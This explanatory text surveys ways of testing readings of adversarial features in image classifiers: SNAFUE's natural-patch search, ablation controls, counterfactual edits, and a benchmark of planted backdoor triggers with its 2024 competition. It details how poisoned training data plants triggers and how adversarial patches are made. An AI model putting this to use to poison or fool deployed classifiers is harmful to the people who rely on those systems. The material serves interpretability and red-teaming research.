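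The coloured circles in a traffic light also glow, sit in a row, and have a dark box around them. The result counts against the idea that only an optimised texture could produce the mistake, but it fits "glowing lamps" as well as "coloured balls". Billiard balls and balloons would help separate these two readings, because they are round and colourful but neither glow nor come in a box. If pasting them in also made the network mistake bees for flies, the "coloured balls" reading would be well supported. If only traffic lights had this effect, the cause would more likely be something else about traffic lights.

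Casper and colleagues (2022) also tried the reverse, pasting bees into images of traffic lights, and reported that these examples failed to produce the intended mistake. So it matters which object fills the picture and which is the small insert, although "Bee ∧ Traffic Light → Fly" looks symmetrical. A more careful reading is that a small traffic light in a photograph of a bee can make this network classify the image as a fly.

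### Automating the search

Designing these tests by hand is slow because someone has to look at the synthetic features, guess at an object, find a picture of it and try again if that fails. By 2022 Casper and colleagues knew of only nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including their own. In a paper that year, they automated the search with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image. Here it consists of the activations in the network's penultimate layer, just before the class scores.

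For one source class and one target class, the method works as follows.

1. The program makes 30 synthetic patches by perturbing an image generator, as in the 2021 paper, and keeps the 10 that fool the network best.
2. It shows the network each of these patches and each of 265,457 natural images, one at a time and on their own, and records the embeddings.
3. It measures how similar each natural image's embedding is to each patch's.
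4. It selects the 300 natural images most similar to any of the patches, leaving out every image for which the network ranks the target class among its ten likeliest answers.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random places into all 50 validation photographs of the source class, and keeps the 10 that raise the network's confidence in the target most.

The natural images come from public photograph collections, including the ImageNet validation set and a collection of surfaces and materials. The fourth step excludes images such as a photograph of a fly, which would make the network answer "fly" without revealing anything new.

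The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two lists of numbers and not on their size. The program first gives each unit a weight. If **u** is the embedding of a natural image, **v** that of a patch, and **w** the list of weights, the similarity is

$$s=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{v})}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{v}\rVert},\qquad w_j=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\Big)$$

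The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. For unit *j*, μ<sub>j</sub> is the average activation over the ten patches and σ<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation, which measures how much the activation varies between them. A unit with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One with the same average and a standard deviation of 3 gets a weight of 0, so the comparison ignores it. (A further weight is meant to favour the patches that fool the network best.)

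These weights reduce the influence of anything peculiar to one patch, but not the influence of a hidden motif that all ten patches share. For example, if every patch has both coloured balls and the same sheen, the units that respond to the sheen keep their weight.

The search is fast because the program computes the embeddings of the natural images once and reuses them for every pair of classes. Pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs would take more than 13 million classifications for each pair, while pasting in 300 takes 15,000.

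Automation also changes what is being tested. In 2021 a person first interpreted the synthetic patch, then tested that reading by pasting in a traffic light. SNAFUE doesn't need a reading. The program returns ten natural images that fool the network, and a person then looks for what they have in common. The search found that pictures of cats make the network mistake photocopiers for printers, and that pictures of young children make it mistake a bicycle built for two for a tricycle. These are real failures with natural images, but a person arrived at the readings "cats" and "young children" only after seeing which images worked. To test those readings, someone would have to paste in pictures of cats and young children that the search had not selected.

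Such readings can be incomplete in the same way as readings of synthetic patches. The 2022 team gave some of the sets to BLIP, a network that writes captions, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries were right about the cats and the children. For the red and orange cars that the network confuses with fiddler crabs, the summary mentioned vehicles, mainly cars, but left out the colour. For a set of pictures with parallel lines, which make the network answer "spatula", ChatGPT reported no clear common theme. The researchers found that a person was clearly better at this task. But even a person who writes "red cars" has not shown that the error depends on both the colour and the object. Testing the network on pictures of blue cars and of red buckets would help show whether one or both matter.

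### How often natural patches work

The 2022 experiments attacked a ResNet18, a smaller network from the same family as the ResNet50 in the bee example. A natural patch's success rate is the share of source photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch pasted in, minus the share it assigns to that class without it. The subtraction matters for related classes, because the network classifies some photographs of bees as flies even without a patch.

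Casper and colleagues began with the nine earlier attacks, three from each of three papers. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine. In most cases these showed features similar to those earlier researchers had found by hand, and some showed features nobody had reported. This is good evidence that SNAFUE can find real weaknesses. It is less informative about false alarms, because the team tried to reproduce only attacks known to succeed and left out the failed one with traffic lights as the source.

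They then extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the five classes with which the network most often confused it and ran one attack per pair. Ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs gave 50,000 patches. As a control, they cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and selected the best at the same rate. In a last experiment, they used the 100 pairings of clothing and traffic-related classes, because a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous.

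| Patches | Number | Share that worked on at least half of the source photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all natural patches | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best natural patch for each pair | 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Similar classes, pieces of target-class photographs | – | 10.4% |
| Clothing and traffic, all natural patches | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the control, patches from images of real flies changed the network's classification from bee to fly only somewhat more often than the natural patches did. A 50% success rate is evidently hard to reach with any natural image of this size, so the 6.9% is a better result than it looks.

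Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, some natural patch fooled the network on at least one source photograph. That standard is low, because each pair had 500 combinations of ten patches and 50 photographs, and the network already confused the classes. The equivalent figure for the clothing and traffic pairs was 87 out of 100, which means more because a sweatshirt does not normally resemble a fire engine. Even for those pairs, one success in 500 attempts would hardly help anyone predict what the network will do.

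All these rates come from two ResNet image classifiers, trained on ImageNet and tested in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE again, on a ResNet50 that they had deliberately trained to have faults. A newer vision model might be much harder or easier to fool with pasted objects, and these rates can't be used to predict which. The reasoning behind the test does not depend on the network, so researchers could repeat it on any model that outputs a confidence for each answer.

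### What else could explain a pass

When a pasted object fools the network, the reading is one of several possible explanations. The most ordinary alternative is that the object was selected for its success, since SNAFUE tries 300 images and keeps the best ten. It chooses them using the 50 validation photographs of the source class, and the success rates are also averages over 50 source photographs. The 2022 paper does not describe a separate set of photographs for measuring the success rates.

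Choosing the ten best images and scoring them on the same photographs probably inflates their rates. Suppose that each of the 300 candidates would make the network misclassify 30% of all bee photographs as flies. In a sample of 50, some would do better than that by luck, and the luckiest ten would average about 45%. The true inflation is likely to be smaller, because the network easily misclassifies some photographs whatever is pasted beside the bee, so luck would separate the candidates less. Researchers could choose the ten images using half of the photographs and score them on the other half. Any drop in the rates would show how much selection had inflated them.

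Selection affects some of the results more than others. The control patches went through a similar selection, so the comparison between 6.9% and 10.4% is fairly reliable. In the clothing and traffic experiment, selection favoured the natural patches, yet all but one of them fell short.

Pasting in a picture also covers part of the original. In the 2022 experiments, each patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in an image of 256 by 256, about 15% of the area, and a badly placed patch could hide the parts of a bee that distinguish it from a fly. The network might then classify the image as a fly because those parts are hidden, whatever the patch shows. This is a serious possibility for similar classes, because the target is already one of the network's most likely mistakes. A comparison with 300 randomly chosen natural images, pasted and screened in the same way, would settle the question. The pieces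 of target-class photographs cannot settle it, because they both cover the bee and add evidence for a fly.

Random images would also show how much the similarity search contributes. Casper and colleagues found that screening more natural images improved the final ten, but making more synthetic patches hardly helped. They believe the patches were redundant, but the reason may instead be that the screening accounted for most of the result.

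A pasted object may simply look like the target. SNAFUE's filter removes images that the network associates with the target class, but some lookalikes get through. In one attack, meant to make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, the search returned pictures of African elephants. The filter let them pass because the network put them in a different class, but we learn from them only that the two kinds of elephant look alike. People can catch such cases by looking at the pictures, or by saying which class each one resembles before they learn the target.

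A subtler difficulty is that some natural images should succeed even if they have nothing visible in common with the successful patches. A ResNet computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so two pictures that produce the same activations get the same scores, whatever they look like to a person. SNAFUE selects images because their activations resemble those of successful patches. Their success isn't certain, though, because SNAFUE records the activations for each picture on its own, and the network may respond differently when the picture is a small insert beside a bee.

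In one of the 2022 attacks, researchers searched for pictures that make the network mistake a damselfly for a dragonfly. They could find no visual similarity among the resulting pictures, although the network treated them alike. Even when the pictures in a set do look alike, the resemblance could be a side effect. If seven of ten successful pictures show cats, for example, the network may be responding to cats or to the soft indoor light in which people photograph their pets.

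Researchers could test this with data the method already produces. Someone who does not know the scores could mark which of the 300 candidates show a cat. All 300 have activations similar to the patches', so if those with cats succeed much more often than those without, the reading predicts something that similarity alone does not. In a stronger test, a person would choose new pictures of cats from a collection the network has never ranked. The traffic light came closer to this standard because people chose it by eye from a description.

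Finally, the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that natural photographs can contain hidden motifs too. A picture of a traffic light might fool the network through a faint texture that has nothing to do with its lamps. This is more likely when an automated search chooses the pictures than when a person does, because the search picks, from hundreds of thousands of images, the few that activate the same units as the patches. If the patches work through a sheen, the search will tend to find natural pictures with that sheen.

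Pasting in many photographs of the same kind of object would show whether the effect depends on a motif that only a few of them contain. If 40 out of 50 traffic lights change the network's label from bee to fly, a stray texture in one photograph is no longer a good explanation. Pasting in different kinds of objects helps test motifs that come with one kind, such as the dark box around a traffic light's lamps. Neither comparison can isolate a motif that always accompanies the named property. If every photographed ball has a shaded edge, someone will have to edit an image to separate the effect of the ball from that of the edge.

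### What a failure may mean

If the traffic light had left the network's answer at "bee", that would not prove the reading wrong, because a natural object can have the right property and still be too weak to change the answer.

The pasted picture may be a poor example of the named property. The lamps could be unlit or too small, or the pasted square could be mostly sky. A researcher can guard against this by pasting in many pictures and asking people who have not seen the results to rate how clearly each one shows the property. If the clearest examples raise the network's confidence in "fly" the most, the reading is at least partly right, even if no single picture changes the network's answer. If the ratings are unrelated to the changes in confidence across a wide range of pictures, the reading is probably wrong.

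Optimisation may also exaggerate a real cause. The optimiser could make the balls brighter, more numerous and more sharply outlined than any in a photograph. Coloured balls could therefore fully explain the patch's effect even if natural ones are too few or too faint to reproduce it. This could be tested by increasing the property in steps, such as pasting in one billiard ball, then four, then nine, or strengthening their colours. A steady rise in confidence would suggest exaggeration, while no change would suggest that the patch works through something billiard balls lack. The test should therefore record the change in confidence as well as whether the answer changed.

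A small pasted picture of a toaster may barely raise a network's confidence in the answer "toaster", so a weak result doesn't show that an object is unrelated to the answer. When Casper and colleagues used pictures of the target class as patches in 2021, they hardly raised the network's confidence in the target. Pieces cut from the centres of those pictures did slightly worse, with an average confidence of 0.0018. Yet the network could normally recognise the same objects when they filled the picture.

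A failed test therefore needs a reference point. Suppose pasting traffic lights into photographs of bees raises the network's confidence in "fly" by only 0.01 on average. If pasting real flies into the same photographs raises it by 0.3, the failure is strong evidence against the reading. If real flies raise it by only 0.02, the test was too weak to reject any reading.

In the clothing and traffic experiment, the synthetic patches usually succeeded and the natural ones almost never did. Casper and colleagues say this suggests a limitation either of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general between unrelated classes. They don't go as far as concluding that the synthetic patches rely on hidden motifs that no natural object has. The 2021 figures make a general limitation of copy/paste attacks look likely, since they also came mostly from unrelated classes, although that experiment used a different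 network and smaller patches.

Pasting real fire engines into the photographs of sweatshirts, with the same sizes and screening, would help show whether the failure of other natural objects is evidence of a hidden motif. If the fire engines also failed, we could infer nothing about hidden motifs from the other failures. If they often succeeded, the problem would be either that the search missed a suitable image or that the collection didn't contain one. An exhaustive search for a few pairs of classes would rule out a missed image. If none of the 265,457 images worked, the synthetic patches would have to depend on something that those images lack or show too weakly, and only then would a hidden motif become one of the leading explanations.

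## Tests that separate the readable part of a feature from the rest

A traffic light differs from the bee patch in shape, background and lighting, as well as in the texture of its lamps, so pasting in a natural object changes many things at once. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by changing one part of the patch, leaving the rest alone, and counting how often the network still classifies the bee as a fly.

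### Removing the fine detail or the object

Slightly blurring the patch, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, removes fine texture but leaves the coloured balls visible. If the blurred patch works nearly as well as the original, fine texture contributed little and "coloured balls" becomes a more plausible reading. If the blurred patch stops working, the original's effect more likely came from a hidden motif in the texture.

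The opposite change destroys the balls and keeps the texture. For example, a researcher can cut the patch into small squares and shuffle them, so that no square contains a whole ball. If the shuffled patch still works, the network doesn't depend on the balls. If it fails while the blurred patch works, that supports the reading "coloured balls". But shuffling leaves the colours in place, so it doesn't test the colour half of that reading, and it creates new edges where the squares meet. Subtracting a blurred copy from the patch avoids both problems, but it leaves the outlines of the balls, which people may still recognise.

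People who have not seen the original patch can check whether each change worked. They should still see balls in the blurred version but not in the shuffled one.

Either the readable part of a feature or its hidden motif can contain the finer detail. In the crane-like patch whose target is "pufferfish", Casper and colleagues suspect that the crane depends on fine detail and the pufferfish-like pattern does not. If so, blurring the patch would remove the readable crane and keep the hidden pufferfish motif, and a patch that still worked after blurring would be evidence against interpreting it as a crane. Researchers therefore need to determine which part a filter removes before they interpret the result.

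### Crossing the two changes

Researchers learn more by combining the two changes in a two-by-two design, in which the patch contains the object, the fine detail, both or neither. The invented figures below give the share of bee photographs that a network classifies as flies with each version of the patch.

| | Fine detail kept | Fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object kept | 80% | 20% |
| Object destroyed | 65% | 2% |

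The object adds 15 percentage points when the fine detail is there (65% to 80%) and 18 when it is not (2% to 20%). The fine detail adds 60 points with the object and 63 without it. The averages are

$$\text{object}=\frac{(80-65)+(20-2)}{2}=16.5,\qquad \text{fine detail}=\frac{(80-20)+(65-2)}{2}=61.5$$

The interaction is the difference between the object's two effects, 15 − 18 = −3 points. Because it is small, each part contributes about the same amount whether or not the other is present. The statement "Coloured balls make a bee look like a fly" would be true of this network, but the balls would account for only about a fifth of the patch's effect, and a hidden motif would account for the rest.

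The averages can mislead when the interaction is large. Suppose the intact patch succeeded 80% of the time, either part alone 5%, and neither 2%. Each part would have an average effect of 39 points, even though either one alone adds only 3. The interaction would be 72 points. A highlight that works only on something round would produce this pattern, and a correct interpretation would have to include both the highlight and the ball.

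The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the table, the object roughly doubles the odds of success when the fine detail is present, but multiplies them by about 12 when the detail is absent. Percentage points are more useful here because they measure how many photographs the network gets wrong. With 100 different photographs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction would be about 7.5 points, so an interaction of −3 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

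### Why the filter needs its own controls

A filter can change a network's answers for reasons unrelated to the patch. If a researcher blurs the whole picture, the bee is blurred too, and the network may mistake it for a fly even without the patch. Suppose the network classified 18% of blurred, unpatched bee photographs as flies. A 20% success rate with the blurred patch would be almost no evidence that the balls fool the network. Blurring only the patch avoids this problem but puts a blurred square in a sharp photograph, which is unusual and could itself affect the network's answer.

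Ordinary patches show how much the filter weakens any inserted picture. Suppose, again with invented figures, that blurring reduces the optimised patch's success from 80% to 20%, and that photographs of real flies, pasted in the same way, drop from 40% to 10%. The blur removes three quarters of the effect in both cases, so the network may just be bad at recognising small, blurred things. The result would point to a motif hidden in the fine detail only if the optimised patch lost a clearly larger share of its success than the photographs did.

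Shuffling needs the same controls. If the network also labels shuffled pictures of ordinary objects "fly", it may be responding to the jumble of edges.

### Printing the patch and photographing it

Printing and photographing a patch blurs it, shifts its colours, adds noise and changes the angle, all at once. In 2021, Casper and colleagues made 100 of their disguised patches and printed the 10 that had produced the highest average confidence in their targets. They photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of sunglasses. The network classified every object correctly without a patch, so the lighting and camera alone did not cause the errors.

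Over the 90 photographs, the network's confidence in the target class averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The team reports that the patches lost less than half of their average effectiveness when printed rather than used digitally. But results varied widely, and the mean and standard deviation imply that at least one photograph scored above 0.6 and at least one below 0.2. The 90 results are not independent, because each patch and each object appears in several photographs. A typical patch from the original 100 would probably have done worse than the selected ten.

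This result makes some kinds of hidden motif less likely. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values would not survive being printed and photographed. Neither would one that relies on a fault peculiar to one set of weights and stops working when the picture is slightly rotated or cropped. Coarser motifs could easily survive, such as a contrast between two colours, a medium-sized texture or the pufferfish-like pattern in the crane patch. The printed toaster sticker made by Brown and colleagues also worked in front of a camera, but that did not show which of its properties made the network output "toaster".

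The way the patches were made also weakens the test. They were optimised under random blur, noise and changes of colour and angle, which favours any pattern that withstands these changes, whether or not people can read it. Blur tests on such patches have the same problem, since a hidden motif may survive blurring because it was optimised under blur. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing a filter not used in the optimisation. For the camera test, they could also print photographs of real objects from the target class to see how well an ordinary picture survives the same treatment.

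### Redrawing the feature from its description

Redrawing the feature from a verbal description removes everything the optimiser put into the pixels. If a person who has only heard the words "coloured balls" draws some, and the drawing makes the network mistake bees for flies, then "coloured balls" is probably the right reading of the feature. Any texture in the drawing comes from the pen or the drawing program, so the drawing could contain a hidden motif from the patch only by coincidence or because any picture of a ball contains it.

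Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, designed an attack that people can copy by hand. Their program overlays one to three black curves on a photograph and adjusts them to lower the classifier's confidence in the right class. Once a doodle works, the program shrinks it as much as possible, because a large drawing could change what the picture shows. The program also moves and distorts the curves at random during the optimisation, so that a copy does not have to be exact.

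The researchers recruited 20 people to copy successful doodles onto photographs with a drawing tablet. In the paper's main example, a doodle causes a ResNet-50 to classify a photograph of a helicopter as an airplane, and so does a person's copy of the doodle. The researchers described the doodle as "three small circles", drew three small circles on other photographs of helicopters, and fooled the classifier again.

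The copy shows that the exact pixels of the curves were unnecessary. The drawings on other helicopters are better evidence for the description, but the people who made them knew the original doodle and could have reproduced its size or position, which the words "three small circles" don't specify. A stricter test would give only those words to people who had never seen the doodle, then compare their drawings with squares or scribbles that use the same amount of ink. If the squares worked just as well, "circles" would be the wrong reading.

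Doodles are an easy case because black lines of constant width leave little room for a hidden texture. Someone redrawing the bee patch has to choose colours, shading and a background, and each choice may matter to the network. A failed drawing is hard to interpret because the reading may be wrong, the description may have left out something visible, or the network may respond poorly to drawings in general. To check for the last problem, researchers can ask the same people to draw flies and see whether those drawings raise the network's confidence in "fly".

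### Trying the feature on other networks

Casper and colleagues also optimised patches against seven classifiers at once, then tested them on a ResNet50 that the optimiser never used. Many failed, but a sizable fraction raised the ResNet50's average confidence in the target class above 0.1. Those successes are hard to explain by faults in a single network's weights, but they could still come from a hidden motif that many networks learn from the same photographs.

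Researchers can learn more from this test by showing each network pictures based on their reading of the patch, as well as the patch itself. Suppose they have ten independently trained classifiers and a set of drawings of coloured balls. If the patch mostly fools the classifiers that the drawings also fool, this supports the reading. If it fools several classifiers on which the drawings have no effect, it probably contains a motif that those classifiers all respond to and the drawings lack. Some classifiers are easier to fool with any picture, so the researchers would also need to try ordinary patches on all ten.

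### Editing a photograph realistically

Filters are too crude to turn balls into cubes while keeping their surface the same. Image generators can make more specific changes. A counterfactual image is a realistic edit of a photograph that changes the classifier's answer. For example, if a classifier stops answering "smiling" when an edit closes a person's mouth, the mouth seems to affect its answer.

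Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search for such an image as

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\ d(x,\tilde{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde{x})<0,\ \ \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}$$

The classifier *f* gives the original photograph *x* a positive score. The program searches for the smallest change *d* that makes the score negative while keeping the edited photograph *x̃* within *M*, the set of realistic images. In practice, an image generator enforces this constraint.

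This formula doesn't require the edit to change anything people would notice. According to the same paper, a classifier's score can rise and fall erratically even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change will tend to find these irregularities, producing a realistic picture with a hidden motif.

The usual terms, "true" and "false" counterfactual, are confusing here. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls a counterfactual "true" if it changes the classifier's answer by altering a feature that defines the class, and "false" if it alters one that merely accompanies the class. Suppose a classifier learned to detect smiles from photographs in which smiling people usually had a bold watermark in the corner. Editing the mouth would give a true counterfactual, and editing the watermark would give a false one. The false one still correctly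 explains the classifier, because it reveals that the classifier relies on the watermark. An edit that exploits a faint irregularity explains nothing people can use, whether it occurs on the mouth or the watermark.

A person or a model has to judge which feature an edit changed. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), this "teacher" can be a person who knows the subject or a second classifier trained on data without the misleading association. The paper argues that edits can reveal causes that heatmaps miss, such as an object's size, a picture's overall colour, or the absence of something.

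The tools that make an edit readable can also introduce changes of their own. Some methods steer the edit with a second, adversarially trained classifier, which tends to produce more meaningful changes. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that people may then attribute those changes to the classifier under test. The paper's method uses a heatmap to choose an important region and edits only there. This prevents unnecessary changes elsewhere, but the method also cannot reveal a cue outside that region.

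### Detecting edits that only exploit the classifier

In their work on desiderata, Bender and colleagues check each edit on a second network. They train it to imitate the original classifier, but start from different random weights. If an edit changes the answers of both networks, it probably doesn't depend on an accident in the original's weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that pass this check:

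$$\text{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{both networks change}}}{N_{\text{original changes}}}$$

The table gives this rate for three earlier methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, and for the team's own method, SCE. The classifiers judged whether people were smiling, or whether tissue contained a tumour. In one version of the smiling task, the researchers added a copyright tag whose appearance was linked to smiling in the training pictures.

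| Method | Smiling | Smiling, with copyright tag | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 98.0% | 55.9% | 29.2% |
| DiME | 91.0% | 12.4% | 44.6% |
| FastDiME | 78.0% | 14.8% | 60.0% |
| SCE | 92.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

All four methods did fairly well on the ordinary smiling task. With the tag, DiME changed the original classifier's answer in 88.5% of attempts, but only about one in eight of those edits also worked on the imitation. A person who relied on DiME's successes would mostly have seen edits that exploit one network. SCE scored much better, possibly in part because it searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and the researchers check edits in a similar way.

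Like any transfer test, the check can pass a meaningless pattern. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) note that this would happen if the pattern fooled every classifier trained on the same data, and they found signs of it in a task about blond hair. SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, but a random sample of its edits often showed masks and textures that did not belong on a face. Their new method, DiDAE, scored lower (82.7%), but its edits looked more like real changes of hair colour or sex.

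The researchers therefore give most weight to whether the edits help repair the classifier. If the teacher judges that an edit changed only a spurious cue, they add the edited picture to the training set with its original label. After retraining, they test the classifier on real photographs in which the cue no longer predicts the class, and calculate the share of earlier errors that were eliminated. On the blond-hair task, this share was 35.5% with DiDAE and 23.4% with SCE, although SCE had the higher non-adversarial rate.

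The paper claims that a meaningless edit cannot inflate this measure because the classifier learns nothing from it. That claim is probably too strong, since the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from changes people cannot see. Still, a meaningless edit is unlikely to help the classifier much on photographs that break the link between hair colour and sex, so the measure is a useful addition to the transfer check.

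### How well current methods find spurious cues

DiDAE can also search for cues that nobody has named. It starts with a dictionary of 6,144 directions that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the activations of CLIP, a network that compares images with text. A simple approximation of the classifier narrows these down to the directions the classifier seems to use. The program then shifts a photograph's representation along one direction, staying within the range found in real photographs, and an image generator draws the result. The edit counts as verified if the actual classifier's prediction changes and the new picture has moved in the intended direction.

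In one test, Bender and colleagues selected training photographs so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat" instead of "lifeboat". The water jet ranked first. The approximation had predicted 444 changed answers for it, of which 92 were verified. A direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second by the approximation alone, with 309 predicted changes, but only 4 of them were verified.

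The researchers also examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The method found graffiti, a spurious cue for freight cars that earlier researchers had reported, and rail tracks, which were new. The tracks had 40 verified changes, but many of these edits recomposed the whole scene, and some left no railway car at all, so they did not isolate the rails. The classifier may be responding to the view down an empty railway line. Verification confirms that a direction changed and that the classifier's answer changed with it, but people still have to interpret what the direction means. The automatic names were a poor guide, since the direction called "bin" changed the body of the car.

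Researchers may find a cue but still have trouble removing its influence. For the boats, retraining raised accuracy, averaged over photographs with and without the cue, from 95.5% to 98.1%. In a harder task, where a classifier used the background to distinguish crocodiles from lizards, accuracy started at 57% and reached only 64%.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways of correcting classifiers when data are scarce and the spurious association is strong. Correction with counterfactual images was the most consistently effective. An automated method that finds cues by grouping similar heatmaps worked less well when the features were complex or when few photographs broke the association. Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.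 In the 2026 paper on DiDAE, Bender and colleagues call for a study in which people judge unselected edits without knowing which method made them. Their edit-quality scores cannot distinguish a meaningful change from a hidden motif that fools several networks, and they describe the repair measure as coarse and dependent on the teacher.

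## Tests with planted triggers, where the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary classifier mistakes a bee for a fly, so researchers can check an interpretation of a feature only against the network's behaviour. To create a case where they know the cause, they can deliberately train a fault into a network, such as answering "goose" whenever a picture of a strawberry appears in a photograph. They then generate features that make the network answer "goose" and ask people who don't know the trigger what the features show. If someone answers "tomato", the researchers know that the interpretation is wrong.

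*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark based on this idea. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would easily recognise.

### Twelve planted faults

The team altered or relabelled a small share of the ImageNet photographs, then trained a ResNet50 for two more passes through the whole set. They chose the wrong answers at random, so there is no natural connection between, for example, a strawberry and the answer "goose". The extra training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

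| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Change to the training photographs | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Picture pasted into 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 repainted with the trigger's colours and textures | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 relabelled because they already contained the object | 31–43% |

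Half of the patch and style triggers worked in any photograph. The others worked only with one source class. For example, a strawberry made the network label red wolves as geese. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also put these triggers into photographs of other classes and left those labels unchanged.

The researchers varied each patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges before pasting it in. Otherwise, the network might have learned that any sharp-edged square means "goose", and the official answer, "strawberry", would have been the wrong explanation.

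### How well people named the triggers

The team compared nine ways of generating features. One was TABOR, a method designed to recover planted triggers. Four were versions of feature visualization, which used either a Fourier basis or a pattern-producing network and targeted either the output for the wrong answer or units inside the network. Another was SNAFUE, which searches for natural images that affect the network the way synthetic patches do. The others were pixel-level patches like the toaster sticker and two kinds of feature-level adversary. One kind alters an image generator's activations, as in the bee patch, and the other retrains the generator to produce many different patches.

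Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the team kept the 10 that scored best on the method's own objective. They showed each method's images to a separate group of 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, some of which were similar to it in colour or meaning. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, bringing the total to 1,000 participants.

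Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single methods were SNAFUE, both kinds of feature-level adversary, and visualization of the output unit with a pattern-producing network, but none of them led people to the right answer more than half of the time on average. TABOR and the Fourier-based visualizations showed no convincing success. People did best on average when they saw all the images together, though the margin was not statistically significant. No method was generally successful with the style triggers.

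Visualizing units inside the network helped less than visualizing the output unit. For each trigger, the researchers picked the ten units in the penultimate layer that most increased the network's score for the wrong answer. They suggest that a network recognizes a trigger through a pattern of activity across several units, and that individual units also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger.

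A multiple-choice score overstates how many people recognised the trigger. If a share *k* of them recognise it and the rest guess at random among eight options, the expected score is

$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{8}$$

The best score any of these methods achieved, 49%, would then mean that about 42% of people recognised the trigger. But people don't guess at random. The researchers suspect that some of TABOR's images, which look essentially like noise, happened to resemble the right option more than the alternatives, so people chose correctly without learning anything about the network.

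The team also used the planted patches to check how thorough SNAFUE's search is. They added the four patch triggers to its collection of natural images, but it returned the right one among its ten best in only two cases. SNAFUE can miss the cause of a failure even when a picture of that cause is in the collection. Its poor results with clothing and traffic objects are therefore weaker evidence that no natural image would have worked.

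### The 2024 competition

The organisers then invited others to beat the 49%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries, which the organisers tested on 100 people in the same way. A team led by Jieun Yun won and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the retrained generator. FEUD, which redraws a rough synthetic trigger using a caption, came second, followed by TextCAVs and by the weak-prior method of Tagade and Rumbelow.

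*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on planted faults, gives FEUD's score for each trigger, which is the share of people who identified it. These scores average about 45%. FEUD came second, so only the winning entry can have beaten the earlier methods. The table pairs some of the scores with FEUD's automatic captions, which Moore and Shriver also published with their code.

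| Trigger → planted answer | How often the trigger worked | People who identified it | Gist of the automatic caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish → albatross | 93% | 92% | A clownfish in water |
| Fork → cicada | 31% | 85% | A fork on a plate |
| Strawberry → goose | 92% | 17% | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out |
| Jaguar style → vizsla | 98% | 13% | A dog in the grass with a toy |
| Elephant-skin style → ice cream | 100% | 5% | A plate of food with bananas |
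| Apple → bucket | 39% | 3% | Hands holding a blue and green object |

A trigger's reliability is evidently a poor guide to how easily people can identify it. Elephant skin changed the network's answer every time, but almost nobody recognised it from FEUD's pictures. Across the four styles, people's average accuracy was exactly what they would have got by guessing.

The 3% for the apple is well below chance, so FEUD's pictures probably led people towards a wrong answer. The jaguar caption suggests one way this can happen. A vizsla is a dog, so the method seems to have produced an image of the target class instead of the trigger, even though its objective penalised resemblance to that class.

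Entrants knew all 12 of these triggers while they developed their methods. Someone who knows that the trigger is a fork may keep the settings that happen to produce forks, without meaning to cheat. The competition's other challenge is therefore more informative. The organisers planted four more triggers and revealed only that they were natural objects. Entrants could use any means to find them and had one guess for each. Casper and colleagues published the guesses in their report on the competition.

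| True trigger → planted answer | SNAFUE | Tagade and Rumbelow | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Carrot → drum | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Chair → coho salmon | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
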